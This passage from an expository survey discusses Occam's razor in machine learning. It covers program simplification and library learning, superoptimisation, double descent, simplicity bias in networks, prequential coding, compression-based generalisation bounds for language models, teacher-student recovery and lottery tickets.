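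The second stage took little computation. Its 10,000 test runs equal ten generations of a population of 1,000, while the evolutionary search may last for hundreds of generations. Helmuth and colleagues recommend simplifying the final program every time. Other researchers got mixed results when they simplified programs during the evolutionary search instead of after it.

One possible reason is that unused code can become useful in later improvements. Some instructions in a Push program do nothing because the data they need isn't available. If a mutation earlier in the program supplies that data, the same instruction may become important in the offspring. Other instructions matter only because they add to the number of waiting instructions, which evolved programs sometimes use as a numerical constant. Helmuth and colleagues did not measure whether such code speeds up the search.

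They also doubt that "bloat" is the right word, since Push programs show no general tendency to grow during evolution. Other studies have found that size and generalisation do not always go together. The strong link here may depend on the language and the kind of problem, and these homework exercises have short, exact solutions.

### Turning solutions into a library

A library of shared functions can make the next search easier, whereas simplifying one program at a time does not. The search can pick a library function in one step instead of choosing every instruction inside it.

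Suppose a language has 20 instructions and a task needs a program of 12. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ candidates of that length. If eight of the 12 instructions are already available as one library function, the search needs only five choices from 21 options, or about 4 million candidates. But a library has to be selective, because functions that the task doesn't need enlarge the search. Adding one increases the number of 12-instruction programs by about 80%, and adding 20 multiplies it by 4,096.

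DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, uses compression to make this selection. It works in repeated rounds:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, trying the more probable ones first, with a neural network that suggests which functions are likely to help.
2. It looks for parts that the solutions share, and adds a part to the library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
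3. It trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on random programs written with the new library.

DreamCoder combines the two strategies. It searches for short programs in each round, then compresses the solutions before the next round by changing the language so that programs that used to be long become short. Achille and Soatto's theorem limits the benefit, because past solutions can speed up a search only to the extent that they have something in common with the new solution.

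Finding the shared parts is the difficult step. Two solutions may do the same thing in different ways, and you may have to rewrite one to see what they have in common. DreamCoder therefore considers very many equivalent versions of each solution, which takes a lot of time and memory. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues presented in 2023, compares the code without rewriting it. It starts with a rough outline of a possible function and fills in the details, dropping an outline as soon as the most code it could save is less than the best saving found so far. This made it thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's compression step, but it can miss shared parts that only rewriting would reveal.

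Language models have made the first stage much easier, because they can write working code for many tasks in ordinary programming languages. This code often solves each task separately and repeats itself. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), Kovacic, Chiu and colleagues asked what makes a good shared library for a collection of programs. In simulations and in a study with human judges, minimum description length matched the preferred versions better than the other measures they tried. Their system, Librarian, uses a language model to generate many possible rewritings and chooses among them using that measure.

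This supports shorter code as a guide to what programmers like and can reuse, but it does not settle whether the rewritten code also gives more correct answers on new cases. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined two systems that used language models to build libraries for mathematical problems. The systems hardly ever reused the functions they had stored, and their better results seemed to come from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers. A library that is hardly ever reused makes the system larger without shortening its later searches.

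### Shortening machine code

A superoptimiser looks for the best possible machine code for a small task, usually starting from code that already works. The best code is generally the fastest, which is often but not always the shortest. STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken introduced in 2013, starts with unoptimised compiler output and makes random edits, such as replacing, swapping or deleting instructions. It scores each version by adding the number of wrong output bits on test cases to the estimated running time. It usually accepts edits that lower the score but sometimes accepts one that raises it. At the end, a separate program checks that the new code gives the same results as the original for every input.

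STOKE can pass through incorrect programs on its way to a better correct one, but when it started from the compiler's code, its edits tended to produce variations on the compiler's method. A first phase was therefore added that starts from random code and looks only for correct outputs, and a second phase makes the resulting programs faster. The first phase uses the slow original only to test candidates, which shows that a large working program can be valuable as a specification even when it is a poor starting point for edits.

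Searching from scratch also works for very small tasks. DeepMind's AlphaDev builds sorting routines one instruction at a time and learns from rewards for correct and efficient code. In 2023, Mankowitz and colleagues reported that it had found a 17-instruction routine for sorting three numbers, compared with 18 instructions in the best human-written version they had. For five numbers, it reduced the count from 46 to 42.

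Later exhaustive searches for routines of the same kind proved minimal lengths for some of the smallest. These proofs apply only to a fixed set of permitted instructions, since a richer set might allow a shorter routine. Neither a learned search nor a compressor that stops when it finds no further savings can guarantee minimal length. The proofs are possible because the routines have no loops and few instructions, so a computer can check every case and rule out many unfinished programs at once.

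### When small steps don't lead to a short program

A compressor that changes a program step by step can reach a local minimum, where every small change either breaks the program or makes it longer, even though a much shorter program exists. For example, a program might use a loop to add the numbers from 1 to n. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer and is shorter, but deleting pieces of the loop will never produce it.

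Helmuth and colleagues found that separate simplification runs on the same program can end at different sizes, so some runs stop before reaching the smallest size. Two variants of their simplifier that could restore code they had removed produced smaller programs on average than otherwise similar variants that could only remove code or replace it with empty instructions. Helmuth and colleagues suggest running the simplifier from several starting points.

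Merging has the same problem. Hwang and colleagues' system normally rejects any merge that makes the program more than one symbol longer. In the two-node stack example, defining F(x) = (node x) increases the program's size from three symbols to five, so this rule would block the step that leads to recursion. That does no harm with such a short stack, but a larger program might also need to grow before it can shrink.

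The merge that saves the most symbols immediately may also be less useful than another. For two drawings of plants, the system found 17 possible functions. The one that led to the smallest program, with 55 symbols, only combined a colour and a size into one piece of data. The function that came fifth, with 66 symbols, described a whole flower. It captured more of the pattern, and further steps could have shortened the program by merging the colours of the petals. A search that keeps only the smallest program at each step would discard it. Hwang and colleagues used a beam search, which can keep several candidates at once, but in a number of examples they kept only one.

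The online forum essay *My (Mis)Adventures With Algorithmic Machine Learning* describes shortening programs with a table of equivalent expressions. Its author, a programmer, listed expressions in a minimal programming language, gave each about 30 unspecified inputs, and recorded which expressions produced the same result. Longer expressions could then be replaced with shorter equivalents. This caused trouble when two expressions gave the same final result but needed different numbers of inputs before they started computing. The table also can't contain equivalences that require a proof about inputs of every size. For instance, merge sort and quicksort always return the same sorted list, but they work so differently that matching small pieces of code would not turn one into the other.

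The essay also proposes an untested way to shorten a program repeatedly. For some simple computers, one can run a computation backwards from its output and list programs that would have produced it. The search would stop at the first program shorter than the current one, drop all other possibilities, and start again from there. The author expects that this would make small programs easier to find, but that it would be harder to verify how close they are to the shortest.

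OOPS escaped its local minimum in a simpler way. It replaced its 25-instruction program, rather than shortening it, when a fresh search found a five-instruction program that worked for every case. The system always reserves half its time for such fresh searches. Schmidhuber also recommends splitting time equally between any two search methods when nobody knows which one suits the problem, since this takes at most about twice as long as using the better method alone. A large-first search could spend half its time shortening the program it has and the other half searching from the beginning for a short one, using the long program to check the answers.

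## Experiments on network size and generalisation

Large-first search is supposed to end with compression, but engineers who train neural networks often skip that stage. They train a network with many more weights than training examples until it fits every example, then use it at full size. Such networks often predict new cases better than smaller ones. If the number of weights measures complexity, this seems to refute Occam's razor. Experiments published between 2016 and 2019 made the conflict precise, and much of the research since then has been about whether the number of weights measures complexity.

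### Networks that can memorise anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They then trained the same networks again with every label replaced by a random one. Both times they used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error on a few examples. A random label has no connection to its image, so a network can get all the labels right only by memorising them.

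| Network | Weights | True labels: accuracy on new images | Random labels: accuracy on training images | Random labels: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One plain layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks memorised the labels but got only about 10% of new images right, no better than guessing. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network got 95% of the random training labels right. When the researchers randomised only some of the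 CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

The standard guarantees are useless for networks that can produce practically any pattern of answers on the training set, because their VC dimension is far too high. The Occam bound is also useless for the Inception network, which takes 53 million bits to write down at 32 bits per weight. With 50,000 examples, the bound on its error is about 73,000%, far above the maximum possible error of 100%.

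Measures against overfitting don't explain the good predictions either. Inception classified 86% of new images correctly without them, and 89% when it was trained on randomly cropped images with a penalty on large weights (weight decay). Weight decay didn't stop Inception or the plain networks from memorising random labels, although it did stop AlexNet.

Counting weights therefore can't distinguish a network that has found a pattern from one that has memorised its examples, but measuring description length might. With ten equally likely classes, each random label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so all 50,000 contain about 166,000 bits. Hardly any set of random labels has a much shorter description, so a network that reproduces them from the images must contain about that much information. A network trained on the true labels has just as many weights but may contain far less information,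 though this experiment didn't measure how much.

Later work looked at what else a network learns when it memorises. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on random labels still learned useful features if the training set included altered copies of each image, and only the last layers fitted the labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) pursues the related hypothesis that some layers can still generalise even when the network's final answers don't show it. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that have memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on new images. This is to be expected, because random labels contain no information about other images.

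### Double descent

Textbooks draw a model's error on new cases as a U-shaped curve plotted against its number of parameters. Error falls as added parameters let the model capture more of the pattern, then rises as the model begins to fit accidents in the data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, where a model becomes just large enough to fit every training example.

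Belkin and colleagues' clearest case is a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, like the one in Livni and colleagues' argument about exact fits. The first layer computes N features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. They trained the network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. While N was well below 10,000, the error on new digits followed the usual U-shaped curve. At N = 10,000, the network could just fit every training example but could not classify new digits. With still more features, the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U.

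Someone who applied Occam's razor by counting weights would have chosen the smallest network that fitted all the examples, which was the worst network in the experiment.

Two-layer networks with all their weights trained gave a similar curve. With 4,000 digits and ten classes, the threshold was at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden neurons. Belkin and colleagues point out that, by the same rule, a network might need a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly. Many of the networks then used for ImageNet were smaller, so the classical U-shaped curve applied to them.

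Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to another kind of simplicity. Above the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and their method selects the one with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the only data point requires the weights to add up to 1. A single weight gives a norm of 1, while 100 weights of 0.01 each give a norm of only 0.1. A larger class can therefore contain solutions with a smaller norm, which in these experiments means smoother functions. In an example with ten data points, the norm fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000. Belkin and colleagues call choosing the smoothest function that fits the data "a form of Occam's razor".

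Double descent was described before it was given that name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites physics papers on simple networks from 1989 and 1990.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for double descent in modern networks. In one experiment they trained versions of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. They varied the width of the layers and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. The error on new images peaked where the network was just wide enough to fit the training set.

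Training time had a similar effect. In a large enough network, the error fell, rose, then fell again as training continued. In a translation task, some networks did worse when the training data grew from 4,000 sentences to 18,000, because the extra sentences raised the threshold to the size of those networks.

To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error on average. They hypothesise that increasing this complexity reduces the error on new cases when it is well below or well above the number of examples, but may increase the error when the two are about equal. They concede that the hypothesis is informal, since they chose the cut-off for "almost no error" by rule of thumb and have no definition of "well below" or "well above".

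Their intuition for the peak is that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data. If 15% of 50,000 labels are wrong, recording which ones and their values takes about 54,000 bits. A network that barely has room for this must distort the rest of its function, whereas a larger network can fit the wrong labels with less distortion. The minimum description length rule wouldn't select the network at the peak either, since exceptions take as many bits inside a program as outside it.

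The peak also depends on conditions that engineers usually avoid. Nakkiran and colleagues found only a plateau on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, although a peak did appear on translation tasks and on a similar image collection with 100 classes. The peak usually disappeared if they stopped training at the best moment. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes a reproduction of the rise and fall during training that also relies on deliberately wrong labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that practices such as early stopping may be the reason. The success of very large networks still needs explaining.

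### What the horizontal axis counts

Belkin's team had also found double descent in decision trees. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated that experiment and noticed that the horizontal axis combines two ways of adding parameters. At first, a single tree gains leaves until every leaf is pure and it can't grow further. After that, the only way to add parameters is to average several full-grown trees. The second descent begins exactly where the experiment switches from enlarging one tree to averaging many.

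Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves gave the classical U-shaped error curve, and adding trees only reduced the error. They could move or remove the peak in error by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier or later. They found the same with boosting, which builds a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

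Random features are a harder case because there seems to be only one quantity to vary. But when there are more features than examples, the solution with the smallest norm makes exactly the same predictions as a two-step method. The first step summarises all the features in n combinations, where n is the number of examples, without using the labels. The second fits n weights to the labels. Adding features beyond n improves the summary but doesn't increase the number of fitted weights. Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks by alternating between fitting more weights and adding features to the summary.

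They propose counting effective parameters instead. Every method they studied predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels. With n training examples, the effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs in question. For example, a method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples gives each a weight of 1/k. The squares add up to 1/k, so the method has n/k effective parameters. With 10,000 examples, copying the nearest label uses 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging the nearest 100 uses 100.

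On new inputs, the effective number of parameters did not increase beyond the point where the horizontal axis switches from one way of adding parameters to another. When Curth and colleagues plotted the error against this effective number, the double descent curve became U-shaped again.

They left open whether this also works for deep networks. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the measure by treating each small training step as approximately linear. They then trained two-layer networks of increasing width to distinguish cats from dogs. The effective number of parameters kept rising with network size on the training images, but on new images it fell once the networks had passed the threshold. The method requires small training steps and so much extra computation that Jeffares and colleagues think it is probably impractical for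 extremely large networks.

These results remove the contradiction with the textbook curve, but they don't fully explain why larger networks end up simpler, because the effective number of parameters can be calculated only after training. It also measures how much a model smooths the training labels, rather than how many bits it takes to describe the model. A model that copies the nearest label gets the highest effective number whether the labels follow a simple rule or no rule.

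### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

One explanation for the simplicity of large networks is that most settings of their weights compute simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions.

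Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random settings of the weights for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons, and recorded which function each setting computed. As a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, they used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on the number of new patterns in the string of the function's outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. The padding argument predicts a similar pattern for blind program search, because short programs have more padded copies.

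Other researchers had observed this bias towards simple functions but found it hard to change, so they couldn't tell whether it made networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues used a type of neuron for which larger initial random weights weaken the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased network did significantly better when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fitted the training inputs did no better than chance.

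Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, the probability of any one function roughly halves with each bit, so the two effects cancel out, and drawing a simple function is about as likely as drawing a complex one. With the weaker bias, most functions drawn are complex because there are so many more of them.

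Mingard and colleagues also imposed a hard limit by discarding every function above a certain complexity. The limit worked best when it equalled the complexity of the target. Raising it above that increased the errors of the weakly biased network and the random learner, but made little difference to the strongly biased network, which hardly ever chose complex functions even without a limit. If large networks generally favour simple functions this strongly, training one is closer to searching short programs first than its size suggests.

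One objection to this explanation is that engineers train networks by gradient descent and don't draw their weights at random. Mingard and colleagues reply that, to a first approximation, gradient descent finds each function as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the data would. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared the two procedures in 2024, using small training sets. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent but not when sampled at random, so the benefit of width came from gradient descent. Deeper networks generalised worse under both procedures.

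Another objection is that not all networks have this bias. In the same year, Damien Teney and colleagues found that it depends on components such as the type of neuron and the way layers rescale their signals, and that one can build networks that prefer complex functions. Having many weights is therefore not enough to make a network prefer simple functions.

A preference for simplicity can also mislead. Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020) joined images from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits, so that either half of the picture was enough to identify the class. The networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy dropped to chance, although the CIFAR-10 image still identified the class.

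### Paying for each prediction

Sampling functions this way is feasible only for tiny problems. For larger ones, prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") gives a description length without encoding any weights.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but only the sender has the labels. They agree on a network design, its starting weights and a training method. The untrained network gives each class a probability of 1/10, so sending the first label takes 3.32 bits. Both then train their copies of the network on this label and use them to predict the next one. If the network gives the correct label probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits. That is about 0.01 bits for a probability of 99%, one bit for 50%, and nearly seven bits for 1%. After the last label, the receiver has all the labels and the same trained network as the sender.

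The method also works for the alternating string of 1,000 bits with ten errors. A simple predictor can estimate the chance of an error at each place as (errors so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). This estimate starts at 50% and soon falls to around 1%. Wherever the errors are, the code lengths add up to about 88 bits, exactly what it took to state the number of errors and list their positions. The predictor doesn't need to be given the error rate, but learning it adds bits because the early predictions are poor.

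Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied prequential coding to deep networks in 2018. To save computation, they retrained the network only at intervals, after whole batches of labels. They compared the result with other ways of encoding the CIFAR-10 labels:

| Code for the labels | Bits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels listed without a network | 166,000 | – |
| Network with 32 bits per weight | over 400 million | 93% |
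| Variational code, which leaves the weights imprecise | 89,000 | 67% |
| Prequential code | 45,000 | 93% |

On handwritten digits, the prequential code needed only about 4,000 bits for 60,000 labels, or 2% of the length of a plain list.

These figures provide a measure in bits, which the experiment with random labels lacked. The true labels take about a quarter as many bits to encode as random ones, even though the network has the same number of weights in both cases. A network with millions of weights can therefore be a short hypothesis when its length is measured in bits.

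The prequential code length of each label depends on how well the network predicted that label before training on it, so the total length itself measures generalisation. It would therefore be circular to support the razor by saying that a network generalises because its prequential code is short. The result still shows that good prediction and short description remain closely linked in large networks when description length is not measured by counting weights.

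### Guarantees for compressed language models

The Occam bound doesn't apply to Blier and Ollivier's code, because the receiver needs the training images to rebuild the network. Obtaining a guarantee requires compressing the network itself.

Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues computed generalisation bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They trained models with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on about eight million web pages, and counted each page as one example.

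The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. Stored at 32 bits each, they take up about 500 bits per page. The bound limits the gap between training loss and true loss to a quarter of the possible range only if the whole model takes up no more than about 0.18 bits per page. That is 1.4 million bits in total, or about a hundredth of a bit per weight.

The description can be this short because a small program can generate the random starting weights from a single number, the seed. Lotfi and colleagues let training change the weights only along a limited set of directions, which the seed also generates. They stored only how far training had moved along each direction, rounded to one of a few values. The best guarantee was a loss of at most about 12 bits per token. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, so the guarantee is better than chance, but weak. Larger models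 were more compressible and had better guarantees than smaller ones.

Models compressed this severely write poor text. In a second paper that year, members of the same group therefore counted tokens instead of pages, which gave them about a thousand times as many examples. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the usual proof doesn't apply. But the difference between a token's actual loss and its expected loss, given the text before it, is zero on average, whatever that text was, and this is enough to prove a bound of the same form. The new bound gave a non-trivial guarantee for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta had released for practical use. The guarantee covers new continuations of passages in the training data, but not entirely new documents.

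A rough calculation shows how the number of bits per weight affects such a bound. Suppose a model has 20 training tokens per weight, which is about the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation, and a training loss of 4 bits per token. Mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction caps its loss at 19 bits per token.

| Bits per weight | Bits of model per training token | Largest possible gap | Guaranteed loss per token |
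|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.6 | 14.1 | 18.1 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

At 32 bits, the guarantee is worse than even guessing. At 4 bits, it is clearly better but still far above the 4 bits observed in training. The last row is somewhat too favourable because rounding weights to 2 bits usually raises the training loss.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tightened the bound by using the actual variation in the loss, since few tokens have a loss near the maximum. If the number of tokens per weight stays constant, this variation and the error from rounding the weights both shrink as models grow, so the bound on the gap between training and test loss shrinks too.

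The paper uses prequential coding to explain why larger models tolerate more rounding. The information a model has absorbed is roughly the sum, over all training tokens, of the amount by which each token's loss exceeds the final loss. A formula for the loss that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to their training runs in 2022 gives about 6 bits per weight for a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, and just under 2 for one with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The larger model contains more information in total but less per weight. These figures are estimates of what an ideal code could achieve, not sizes of actual files.

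### A large class with a soft preference

Andrew Gordon Wilson brought these results together in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that large networks' behaviour seems strange only to people who think preventing overfitting requires excluding complex hypotheses. The alternative is to allow a very flexible class of hypotheses and add a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit the data.

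One of his examples is a polynomial of very high degree, the standard illustration of overfitting. If training penalises the higher powers more heavily than the lower ones, the polynomial stays close to a straight line when the data lie on a line, and bends when they follow a curve. It can also fit pure noise. Solomonoff's ideal method has the same structure, since it admits every program but gives long ones less weight.

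Wilson also argues that none of the puzzling results is peculiar to neural networks. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, can fit random labels and still generalise on real ones. Double descent also occurs in linear models, and researchers described it three decades before it became well known. In the second descent, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, and generalisation bounds based on compressed size can follow the double descent curve. On this account, Occam's razor still holds if simplicity means a short description rather than few parameters.

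The theory of such guarantees remains in dispute. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019) constructed cases in which gradient descent generalises well but every bound of a certain broad type guarantees almost nothing, even if it covers only the networks that gradient descent returns. The compression bounds avoid this problem because they apply to a compressed network, which may differ from the original. Critics can therefore object that these bounds explain why the compressed network generalises rather than why the original does, although this objection is weaker when the two networks give nearly the same answers.

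Researchers also disagree about the source of the soft preference for simplicity. Mingard's sampling experiments suggest that it comes from the design of the network, Peleg and Hein's comparison suggests that it comes from gradient descent, and Belkin explains it by the norm of the weights. They define simplicity differently too. A smooth function can take many bits to write down, and a short program such as Rule 30 can produce a very jagged one.

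Wilson's account also leaves open whether the network has to be large. The Occam bound gives a small network and a large one the same guarantee if they have the same description length and training error. If large networks have an advantage beyond fitting the data more closely, it must be that training finds compressible solutions in them more easily. Testing this requires compressing a large network and then trying to train the resulting small network directly.

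## Experiments that train a large network to obtain a small solution

Two hidden neurons are enough for a network to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true, but researchers have known since the 1980s that gradient descent finds a solution more easily when the network has more than two. Training a small network may therefore fail to find a small solution even when one exists. Experimenters have tested this in two ways. Some generate the data with a small network, which guarantees that a small solution exists. Others compress a large trained network and then try to train the compressed design from scratch.

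### Students the same size as their teacher

In a teacher–student experiment, one network (the student) trains on answers produced by a small network with known weights (the teacher). Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used about the simplest networks possible. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds up the outputs of its neurons. Safran and Shamir computed the average error over all possible inputs exactly, so students could not fail for lack of data.

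They trained 1,000 students from random starting weights for each combination of sizes up to 20 neurons. The table gives the share that got stuck in a spurious local minimum, where the error is above zero but every small change to the weights raises it:

| Neurons in the teacher | Student of equal size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
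| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

Theorems about the hardness of training minimal networks concern worst-case data. The data here were easier, with random inputs and teacher neurons with orthogonal weight vectors, but small students still usually failed once there were more than about a dozen neurons.

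In the trap for six neurons, five of the student's neurons nearly match five of the teacher's. The sixth points away from the teacher neuron it should match, and the other five have shifted slightly to compensate. Turning the sixth neuron around would first increase the total error, so gradient descent leaves it where it is. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) sorts the traps in such networks into families by how many student neurons point the wrong way, and each family has its own level of error.

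Restarting training is an alternative to adding neurons. An 18-neuron student succeeds in about one run in ten, so finding the small solution directly takes about ten runs on average. With 20 neurons, none of the 1,000 runs got stuck. Searching for the small solution directly therefore works here too, but larger teachers require more restarts.

Safran and Shamir conjectured that enough extra neurons might remove all the bad minima in their setting. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a bad minimum that remains however many neurons are added, in a related setting with two-dimensional inputs and positive output weights. Splitting a badly placed neuron into several copies, with its output weight divided among them, leaves the larger network stuck in the same way. The existence of a bad minimum doesn't determine how often training ends up there,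 and in the experiments two spare neurons were enough to avoid all of them.

### Recovering the teacher from a larger student

A student that has solved the task with spare neurons is still too large. Shrinking it is easier than one might expect, because a larger student that reproduces the teacher perfectly must contain the teacher. If a teacher neuron has an output weight of 3, the student may have one neuron with the same input weights and an output weight of 3, or two neurons with those input weights and output weights of 1 and 2. Any remaining neurons must either cancel out, such as a pair with identical input weights and output weights of 5 and −5, or contribute something simple, such as a constant that the next layer can absorb.

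Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Train students of increasing width on the teacher's answers until one reaches almost zero error.
2. Train several students of that width from different starting weights.
3. Pool the first-layer neurons of all the students and group those with nearly the same input weights. Copies of teacher neurons turn up in student after student, while leftover neurons differ from one to the next.
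4. Replace each large group with a single neuron, and discard the rest. If the teacher has more layers, repeat the process for the next one.
5. Adjust the weights of the small network with some further training.

The experiments used deliberately difficult teacher networks whose outputs resemble checkerboards. For one teacher with four neurons and four inputs, none of 20 students with four neurons reached zero error. When the students had at least twice as many neurons, the procedure recovered a four-neuron network that matched the teacher to the limits of the computer's precision. With students four times as wide as their teachers, it recovered 118 of 150 teachers. In all but seven of those 118 cases, the recovered network had exactly as many neurons as the teacher.

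Large-first search clearly succeeded here, since training at the final size failed and going through a larger network worked. The result also differs from learning three-term DNFs, where shortening the easily found 3-CNF was as hard as the original problem. The 3-CNF spreads the three terms over many clauses, whereas a perfect student contains each teacher neuron in recognisable form.

Ordinary pruning did not work as well. Martinelli and colleagues tried three pruning methods on students of a network trained on handwritten digits, and none reached both the teacher's size and a low error. They suspect that shrinking a network gradually brings back the difficulty of training small networks, whereas their procedure shrinks each layer in one step after the students have finished training.

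The procedure needs students with very low error, which takes a lot of computation, so Martinelli and colleagues have applied it only to small networks. It also worked less well when the teacher had many neurons per input. For networks trained on real images, the recovered version usually had at most about a quarter more neurons than the original, but in one case it had almost twice as many. The students in these tests still imitated the outputs of an existing network, whose size was known. A set of labelled photographs doesn't include such a network, so nobody can say beforehand how small the solution could be.

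### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. If they then train the remaining connections from new random weights, the result is usually worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the small network could learn well if it got its old starting weights back. Their procedure has four steps:

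1. Give a network random starting weights and save them.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset each remaining weight to its saved starting value.

Repeating this and removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time gave smaller networks than doing all the pruning in one step. Frankle and Carbin call a resulting network a winning ticket if it trains at least as fast as the original and is at least as accurate.

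The first network in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its best point 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy peaked with 13.5% of the weights left, at 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. With 3.6% left, about 9,600 weights, the network matched the original. Three larger networks for CIFAR-10 photographs improved their accuracy by up to 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights remained.

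Frankle and Carbin then kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights. In the digit network with 21% of its weights, the new starting weights made learning 2.5 times slower and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The gap grew with further pruning. For two of the photograph networks, though, moderate pruning improved accuracy even with new starting weights, so the choice of connections had some value without the original weights.

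"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" conjectures that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, so one of them is more likely to have lucky starting weights. The paper doesn't test this conjecture. Its experiment also doesn't provide a way to train small networks from the beginning, because it identifies the lucky subnetwork only after training the large network. Reducing the network to 3.6% of its weights takes about 15 rounds of training.

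The ticket also contains information from that training. Listing which 3.6% of 266,000 connections to keep takes about 60,000 bits, even if the starting weights come from a short random seed. Those bits were found by training the large network on the data, so when the small network learns quickly, part of the search has already been done.

### The same connections with new starting weights

Later experiments with larger networks weakened the original claim. Resetting the weights to their initial values no longer worked well, so researchers had to rewind them to a point some way into the large network's training. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that a winning ticket mostly relearns the solution the pruned network had already reached.

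Adnan and colleagues investigated why a ticket's pattern of connections fails with other starting weights. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and different starting weights lead to different orders. Suppose the fifth neuron detects vertical edges in one network, and the twelfth neuron does so in another. The first network's pattern keeps the inputs that the fifth neuron needs to detect vertical edges, but in the second network the fifth neuron has another function.

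To correct this, they trained two full networks, matched the neurons that responded similarly to the same images, and reordered the pattern accordingly. They tested this on standard image networks, mostly with 80% to 97% of the weights removed. In the second network, the reordered pattern gave better accuracy than the original, and its advantage grew as they removed more weights. Matching was more accurate in wider networks.

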